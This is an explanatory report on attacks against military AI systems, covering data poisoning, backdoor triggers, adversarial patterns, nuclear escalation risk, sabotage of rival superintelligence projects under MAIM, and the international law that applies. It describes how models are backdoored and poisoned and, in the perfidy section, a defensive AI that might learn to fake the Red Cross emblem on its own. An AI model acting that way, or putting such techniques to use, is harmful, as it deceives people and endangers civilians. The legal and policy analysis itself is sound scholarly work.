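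Participants in Kunertova's workshop considered how NATO might respond to a mass attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. The options ranged from diplomacy to a nuclear weapon built to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, and agreed that using the nuclear weapon over NATO territory would be unacceptable. The study concludes that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether AI was involved.

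That conclusion is harder to apply to an integrity attack, because the victim's own weapons may do the damage. If an enemy forges a record and an army bombs a school as a result, the army itself caused the casualties. The workshop did not test a case like this. Kunertova says that a successful attack on AI that a unit cannot operate without might justify a stronger response than a tit-for-tat cyber exchange. She leaves open whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation, which is partly a legal question.

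The attacker may also cause more harm than it intended. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a service poisoning data only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

Nuclear forces raise the stakes. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three kinds of escalation, and an integrity attack could contribute to any of them:

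- In deliberate escalation, a state intends to escalate. It might strike first because corrupted intelligence had convinced it that a nuclear attack was imminent.
- In inadvertent escalation, a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. It might tamper with a system for conventional targeting that, unknown to it, also served nuclear forces.
- Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorized actions, such as an officer responding to a false warning.

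Inadvertent escalation is plausible because some military systems serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launches missiles with either kind of warhead. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that a state whose satellites came under cyberattack might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were the target.

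Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control, but this does not protect the information behind those decisions. The philosopher David Danks, writing for IEEE Spectrum, argues that attacks on AI are not necessarily destabilizing when a person can see the same evidence, because people readily recognize a turtle that software has labelled a rifle. He is concerned about surveillance, where there is too much data for people to check. AI built into a sensor may pass on only what it classifies as unusual, and the original picture may no longer exist when an officer wants to see it. People are less reliable at detecting forged documents than altered pictures, so Danks's remedy of keeping a human involved addresses only some of the attacks that could mislead a nuclear command.

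None of these sources describes a nuclear alert caused by an attack on AI. Many steps separate a poisoned dataset from a nuclear launch, and people and independent sensors can interrupt the process at several of them. Even a small probability matters, however, because the result could be a nuclear war.

### Geist on deception and machine sensing

Many strategists fear that AI will become so good at finding mobile missile launchers and submarines that a state could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Geist disputes this in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI can help the side that hides as well as the side that searches, and that deception may improve faster than machine sensing.

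An attacker must find nearly all of a country's mobile nuclear launchers. If the country has 50 and a recognizer correctly identifies 90 percent of them, five remain, and five nuclear missiles may be enough to deter an attack. If the country also fields 200 decoys and the recognizer rejects 90 percent of them, the attacker will still aim a missile at each of the other 20 instead of at a real launcher. Repeated surveys will not correct these errors if the deception exploits a lasting flaw in the recognizer.

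The evidence on cameras partly supports Geist, since cheap concealment often works. But developers can retrain their models quickly, and ships and launchers must move, communicate and resupply, which leaves traces that several kinds of sensor can detect. Nobody can yet say which side will stay ahead.

If deception wins, the effect on stability is mixed. A state that expects its launchers to survive has less reason to fire them early in a crisis, but similar techniques could create signs of an attack that isn't happening. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "fog of war machine", an AI that generates elaborate deceptions, among the superweapons that might upset the nuclear balance. Such a machine may be less dangerous when it hides launchers than when it feeds false tracks to a rival's early-warning system, which could be catastrophic for both countries.

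### Sabotaging AI that a rival is still building

Hendrycks and his co-authors focus mainly on superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might dominate the others or lose control of the AI. They argue that rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and disable the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

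Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with model weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities. They consider sabotage relatively easy and protection against it impractical. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend clarifying the ladder, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

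*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responds to the proposal and evaluates its implications for AI policy. In the online magazine AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold objected that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which he considers harder than the proposal acknowledges. A state that misses a secret project won't stop it, and one that mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for superintelligence may attack without cause.

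Covert sabotage also fits badly with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers benefit because training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer who blames bad luck for a failed run will simply train the model again. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. Developers will then be quick to suspect their rivals, and may mistake an ordinary software fault for an attack.

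Corrupting the data or weights of a very capable model could be dangerous, because the model might behave in ways that nobody intended instead of failing as the saboteur wants. That would increase the risk of losing control, which the sabotage was supposed to reduce. Breaking the cooling system is a safer way to stop a project, but it attacks availability rather than integrity and is much easier to notice.

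Physical strikes avoid the disclosure problem because threatening them doesn't reveal a flaw that the developer can patch. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* recounts that Iran's Revolutionary Guards struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The newspaper cites a Guardian report calling this perhaps the first documented case of a state deliberately attacking commercial data centres to weaken an enemy's military and intelligence capabilities. The strikes support the claim that states will attack data centres, but they took place during a war, and MAIM requires a credible threat to do the same in peacetime, possibly against a nuclear power.

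The argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't depend on sabotage working every time. A government that thinks its project has a fair chance of being wrecked may prefer inspections to a race. Its choice will depend on how it weighs that risk against the danger of letting a rival finish first, and no Cold War precedent settles the question.

### Sharing data among allies

Allied armed forces pool radar tracks, pictures and intelligence reports, and NATO is building a shared digital network to combine them faster. One member's corrupted data can then mislead the others. If each of NATO's 32 members had an independent 2 percent chance of contributing corrupted data, the chance that at least one did would be

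1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48 percent

A false record can also return to the country that first shared it. If one ally shares a forged ship track and a second includes it in a report sent back to the first, the track appears to have two sources.

An alliance member that discovers tampering ought to warn the others, because otherwise they will go on using bad data. But the member may lose access to shared intelligence if it does, and the warning could reveal to the enemy that the attack worked. RAND Europe's advice to share information about incidents will work only if members expect to be helped rather than excluded when they report one.

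Good records make it easier for a country to be honest with its allies about compromised data. Kunertova recommends checking the data that enters decision-support systems and keeping training clearly separate from operations, so that staff can isolate poisoned data before it spreads. If every record also carries its source, allies can stop using the output of one compromised sensor without cutting off the whole country. Her advice to keep sensitive AI opaque to adversaries conflicts with this openness, because an ally can't easily check a model whose workings its owner hides. She warns that this secrecy should not erode accountability inside NATO, but giving more people access to inspect a model also increases the number who can leak its weaknesses.

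Shared systems could also make political decisions harder. NATO depends on its members for some cyber operations, and Kunertova expects this to delay responses in a fast-moving crisis. Corrupted data could make allies disagree about the facts as well. If one country's own radar shows an empty sky where the common picture shows 20 aircraft, the mismatch may be the first sign of tampering. The allies would then have to work out which picture was false while deciding whether to respond to an attack.

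## The law that applies to attacks on AI data and models

No treaty specifically covers poisoned data or deceived models, so lawyers apply general rules of international law. In peacetime, the main ones concern sovereignty, non-intervention and the use of force. Once fighting starts, international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, limits how the parties fight and protects civilians.

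In IHL, an "attacker" is whoever commits an act of violence, who may not be the party that tampered with the AI. "Saboteur" is a clearer word for the party that tampers, and "owner" is clearer for the army that uses the model.

### Peacetime

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority to exercise the functions of a state on its own territory. Denmark's government regards it as a binding rule that also covers cyber activities, so a state that breaches it commits an internationally wrongful act. In 2018, Britain's attorney general accepted sovereignty as a principle but denied that it creates a separate rule against cyber operations.

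If Denmark is right, a foreign service that breaks into a ministry's server and changes data labels may have acted unlawfully even if it coerced nobody. On the British view, the ministry would have to show that the service broke another rule. Even Denmark's position is difficult to apply to poisoned data that a saboteur posts on its own website, because the victim's developers download it themselves.

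An act violates the rule against intervention if it is coercive and concerns matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen apply this rule to US operations against the data China uses to develop AI. They argue that whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended result, not on the type of data or the act of corrupting it. It would be coercive, for instance, if the United States wanted to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China. They acknowledge that there is little state practice to draw on.

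The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. They note that many people consider Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, a use of force, but that no state has officially said so. They compare sabotage that falls short of force with espionage, which international law does not prohibit as such.

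They conclude that a state whose data has been poisoned would usually have no right to respond with armed force. They also conclude that the United States could not justify poisoning Chinese data as self-defence, because building AI is not an armed attack. The operation would have to be lawful without that justification. They say they are not recommending such operations, and they discuss only those meant to slow research. A poisoned model that later kills people is a harder case, because lawyers decide whether an operation counts as force largely by its consequences.

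### Is it an "attack"?

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Anyone who carries out an attack has three main duties:

- Distinction: direct it only at military objectives.
- Proportionality: refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
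- Precaution: verify the target and do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm.

In a military operation that is not an attack, commanders must still target only military objectives and take constant care to spare civilians, but they do not have to make the proportionality calculation.

States disagree about when a cyber operation is violent enough to count as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states that mention the question in their published positions. Six require effects like those of a physical attack, twelve take a broader view that can include disabling a system without damaging it, and six leave the matter open. Israel is one of the six that require physical effects, but it would count cutting power to a military airfield if this was expected to make an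 aircraft crash. France takes the broader view and counts an operation that stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily.

Many lawyers start from *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by international experts sponsored by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. Jensen's *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018) links the project to a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007. The manual gives its experts' opinions and does not bind governments. Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, summarizes its test in Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025): a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts would treat lost functionality as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts.

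These tests suit a disabled computer better than a subverted model. A vehicle recognizer with a backdoor still works on nearly every picture, so it has hardly stopped providing its service. Its owner can repair it by retraining it, without replacing any parts. Whether an integrity attack legally counts as an "attack" therefore depends mostly on what the saboteur could expect the owner's weapons to do in response to the model's wrong answer.

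### Is data an "object"?

International humanitarian law protects civilian "objects" from attack. If data is an object, a saboteur who alters a hospital's records has damaged a civilian object, even if every computer still works. If data is not an object, the alteration matters mainly for the harm it causes to people or physical things.

Biggio and Kastelic count only 11 states that have taken a position on whether data is an object. Seven say it is, at least in some cases, two say it is not, and two want further study. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts said data is not an object, because they understood an object to be something visible and tangible. Schmitt (2015) defended that reading against critics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical or tax records, would create an important gap in protection. CCDCOE's *Attack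 (international humanitarian law)*, a page from the centre that sponsored the Tallinn Manual, quotes Brazil as saying that both this question and the definition of a cyberattack need more thought.

Civilians still have some protection under the narrow view. The Government of Denmark (2023) does not consider data an object, but it includes essential civilian data in the duty of constant care. Under the broad view, a military dataset can still be a lawful target.

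Treating data as an object could make data operations compulsory in some cases. Biggio and Kastelic describe a data centre that an army could attack physically or through its data. When two targets offer a similar military advantage, the Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians less. An army might therefore have to corrupt the enemy's files instead of bombing the building. This assumes the army can predict the effects of the corrupted files, which is much harder when a model is trained on them.

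### Ruse or perfidy

Camouflage, decoys and false messages are lawful ruses of war. Perfidy is the crime of killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming protection under the law, for example by posing as a wounded soldier or a medic. Putting tyres on a bomber or stripes on an army truck is clearly lawful, since neither involves a claim to protection.

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Kwik (2024) imagines soldiers who wear a pattern that makes an enemy model label them "civilian" or "ICRC personnel". The weapon then treats the soldiers as protected, although no person sees a red cross. Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, leans towards the view that this is not perfidy, because the rule concerns an enemy's trust and, in his view, a machine has no trust to betray. He thinks the case for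 perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the false label and cancels a strike because of it.

The soldiers' intentions may matter too. If they only wanted to avoid the label "soldier", and the model happened to output "medic", it is harder to accuse them of abusing medical protection.

Kwik's reading, which he presents as preliminary, fits the wording of a rule written for people. But it would make the ban on perfidy less useful as armies remove operators from the process, and a model exposed to many false medics may be retrained to ignore real ones.

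Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a model falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that the model's owner calls off the strike. Using real civilians as shields is forbidden. Kwik's first instinct is that using imaginary ones is allowed, because nobody is in danger, though he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

A defensive AI might adopt such tricks without being ordered to. In Asser Institute's *[New blogpost] Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese warn that software defending a network could learn to imitate the Red Cross emblem because this makes intruders stop.

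### Who answers for civilians

When a weapon with sabotaged AI kills civilians, each side can accuse the other of being the attacker. Kwik proposes to settle this by asking what the saboteur intended or could foresee. The table explains his categories in plain terms, with examples based partly on his.

| What the saboteur wants from the model | Example | Is the saboteur carrying out an attack? |
|---|---|---|
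| To fire on its owner's forces | A backdoor makes the owner's tanks look hostile | Yes |
| To fire on civilians | Market-goers receive bags that a gun turret mistakes for weapons | Yes, and possibly a war crime |
| To waste shots on anything else | Patterns make the model report tanks that aren't there | Yes, if the saboteur can foresee that the shots will cause harm |
| To overlook the saboteur's forces | A fabric hides soldiers from the model | Usually not, though some lawyers would include serious harm to military capacity |
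| To make more errors of any kind | Poisoned data lowers the model's accuracy | It depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

A saboteur carrying out an attack has the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. In the first row, this would mean waiting to activate the backdoor until few civilians were near the owner's tanks.

Kwik goes further than the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, another guide by legal experts. Under the manual's Rule 45, anyone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, in proportion to how much control they have and for how long. When saboteurs only partly interfere with a weapon, the manual shifts responsibility to them if they intend indiscriminate strikes, but not if they merely foresee them. Kwik would shift it in both cases, because the pattern may be invisible to even a careful owner.

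William Boothby, a retired senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, would leave more of the responsibility with the side that fired the missile. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he sees a strong case for calling a defender the attacker if it takes over a missile in flight and uses it to cause harm. He finds it difficult to call it an attack if the defender merely deflects the missile without choosing where it lands.

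This disagreement is hard to resolve, as a British deception in the Second World War shows. False intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods instead of its intended targets. If foreseeable harm were enough to make a deception an attack, Britain might count as having attacked its own citizens. Kwik's argument is stronger for hidden patterns, since German officers could at least have doubted the reports.

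By his test, a saboteur who poisons training data is less likely to count as an attacker than one who uses a backdoor. A saboteur who only lowers a model's accuracy often can't foresee when, where or how the owner will use the model, whereas one who uses a backdoor chooses when it fails.

In every case, the owner must still monitor its systems and protect civilians from tampering that it could reasonably foresee and identify. Bobenrieth describes a panel that agreed commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways and weigh the risk of poisoned data. Commanders can face prosecution for failing to stop subordinates who they know, or should know, will break the law.

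A saboteur's intent is hard to prove. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technical evidence, since someone who built a precise backdoor almost certainly wanted its effect. Usually only the owner can examine the model, so an army that keeps no records of its training data and the model's outputs may be unable to show that anyone else was at fault.

### A shared dataset, poisoned two years before a war

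Suppose country A fears a war with country B. A's intelligence service bribes a labeller in B who works on a large collection of aerial photographs. B's army trains its targeting model on this collection, and B's emergency service uses it for a model that finds stranded vehicles after floods. A plans to paint a pale stripe on the roofs of its tanks, so the labeller marks several hundred vehicles with that stripe as empty ground.

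On the day of the poisoning, only peacetime law applies. States that share Denmark's position could argue that A violated B's sovereignty, because A's agent corrupted data on B's territory. On the British view, B would have to show coercion, which is difficult because A wants B's army to miss tanks, not to change B's policies. The poisoning is probably not a use of force. B can prosecute the labeller under its own criminal law.

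A year later, during a flood, the rescue model fails to detect a van with a pale roof rack, and a family drowns. IHL doesn't apply because there is no armed conflict. The family might invoke human rights law, but a state's duties to people outside its territory are limited and disputed. B could argue that the deaths made the poisoning a use of force, but it would have to overcome the long causal chain between the two, which includes the flood, the roof rack and the rescue service's reliance on its software.

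When war breaks out two years later, A's tanks advance with pale stripes and B's model misses them. Painting the stripes is a new act that IHL covers, and it is probably a lawful ruse. IHL does not apply retroactively, so it does not cover the earlier poisoning.

Suppose instead that the labeller had marked pale vans as tanks so that B would waste missiles on them, and B's army then struck delivery vans and killed the drivers. It is hard to identify an attack by A to which IHL applied, because A has done nothing new since the war began. B fired the missiles and had a duty to verify its targets. If the error had occurred only when A displayed a trigger during the war, displaying it would have been a new act, and under Kwik's test that act would be an attack if the deaths were foreseeable. A saboteur who controls when the error occurs can therefore have heavier legal duties than one who plants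 an error that needs no trigger, although the untriggered error may be more dangerous.

If A had poisoned the collection during the war, the status of data would matter more. States that regard data as an object would probably treat the pictures as a military objective, because B's army uses them. A would then have to weigh the expected harm to the rescue service against the military advantage of the attack. Costa Rica wants this assessment made at the lowest practical level, according to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*. If the rescue service had a separate folder, A would have to leave it alone. Here, both models are trained on the same pictures, so A could not spare the rescue service's model by avoiding particular files.

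In the view of states that do not regard data as an object, A's main duty would be to take constant care, unless it could expect the false labels to cause deaths or physical damage.

### Two views of poisoning before a war

Major Aaron Conti argues in an article for the Lieber Institute that the United States should do roughly what country A did. He would do this under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning unacknowledged government operations abroad. The president must approve such an action in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Conti thinks recruiting an engineer on the other side would be the most effective way to deliver the poison, but also the most difficult and risky.

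He recommends following the principles of the law of war as a matter of policy, though he says they do not bind such operations in peacetime. Planners would poison only models with a military purpose, avoid those that support civilian infrastructure, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also warns that an adversary whose corrupted system killed civilians might blame the United States.

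Samuel White of the National University of Singapore is more worried about how poisoned data spreads. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), published on the Lieber Institute's website, he points out that military and civilian organizations reuse and share datasets, so poisoned data meant for a targeting model can reach civilian infrastructure or humanitarian systems. Removing its effects from a trained model may be impossible. He thinks the law of war can deal with poisoning during a conflict, and that the serious gap is in the law that applies before a conflict begins.

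Both articles give their authors' own views, not those of the US government or the Lieber Institute. Title 50 determines only who in Washington must approve an operation, and cannot make that operation lawful under international law.

Conti's advice about triggers partly addresses White's concern. A rescue model would rarely encounter an elaborate chequered panel, so a backdoor that only such a panel triggers should do less accidental harm than crude poisoning. But the planners would need to know who else trains on the data, and a covert service may be unable to find out without revealing its interest. Without that knowledge, they could choose a pale stripe that seems safely military as the trigger, and a model used in flood rescue could confuse a car's roof rack with it.

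### Armed groups and the states behind them

The peacetime rules on sovereignty, intervention and force mainly restrict states. A criminal gang that poisons a dataset breaks national law, and the police and courts deal with it. IHL also binds an armed group, but only if the group is organized and the fighting is intense enough to be an armed conflict.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* considers a civil war in which an armed group corrupts or deletes data at the government's military command that shows where warships and aircraft are and whether they are ready to fight. The group may do this whether or not data counts as an object under international humanitarian law (IHL), provided it follows the other rules of IHL. The group also deletes the national registry used for voting, taxes and benefits. Those who regard data as an object consider this deletion unlawful, while others would mainly ask whether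 the group took constant care to spare civilians. The government can still prosecute the group's members under national law, even for acts that IHL permits.

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for a group's conduct if the group acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua. It found that US money, weapons and training for the contra rebels did not make every contra abuse an American act. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

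A government would probably meet that standard if it chose the dataset, supplied the poisoned files and told a hacking group when to insert them, but probably not if it only paid the group and let it choose its own targets. Even then, the government can be responsible for the support it gave. In the same case, the court held that arming and training the contras was an unlawful use of force, and that funding them was unlawful intervention. It is unsettled how far this applies to paying hackers. The victim must also identify the sponsor first, which is often the hardest part.

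### International talks and proposed restraints

The main UN forum for discussing this law is the Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies in international security, a permanent process that began work in 2026. States can use it to discuss how existing law applies, whether it has gaps and whether they need new binding obligations. Poisoned data falls within the forum's broad subject, but its mandate doesn't single out military AI. The preceding working group met from 2021 to 2025 and, in the part of its final report on the law, did little more than note that more states had published their views.

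UN talks on autonomous weapons have dealt more directly with military AI. Under guiding principles from 2019, states that develop such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. This advice is for the weapons' owners and doesn't cover what a saboteur may do. Kwik observed in 2024 that legal discussion of AI weapons had given relatively little attention to the side that interferes with them. In August 2026 Boothby was still calling for answers about who counts as the attacker, and states don't appear to have agreed since then on an international rule about corrupting another state's military AI.

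A group of experts is drafting a manual on the international law of AI in warfare, in a project due to run from 2025 to 2027. Völkerrechtsblog's page *Jonathan Kwik* lists him as a member of the drafting team. Like the Tallinn Manual, the new manual could influence governments but would not bind them.

Biggio and Kastelic want more states to publish their positions and work through realistic cases together. This could expose disagreements that don't show in general statements. For example, two governments that both promise to protect civilians might still disagree about the rescue service's pictures. The ICRC wants states to agree that the wartime rules protecting civilian objects also protect civilian data. Such an agreement would help most if it covered adding false data as well as deleting data.

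White proposes a legal restraint that would apply before a war begins. Under the Martens Clause, from the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. White would use the clause to ask whether poisoning data foreseeably endangers civilians, whether the data supports an essential service, and whether anyone can reverse the damage. He acknowledges that the clause is usually read as applying only in armed conflict and that it provides no precise rules.

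States could turn White's questions into a narrower promise not to corrupt data that hospitals and emergency services depend on. RAND Europe has similarly called for clear red lines. Such a promise would be hard to verify, and saboteurs would have to check who else uses a dataset before tampering with it. It might also encourage an army to store its targeting data with a hospital's, so states would also have to agree to keep the two apart.
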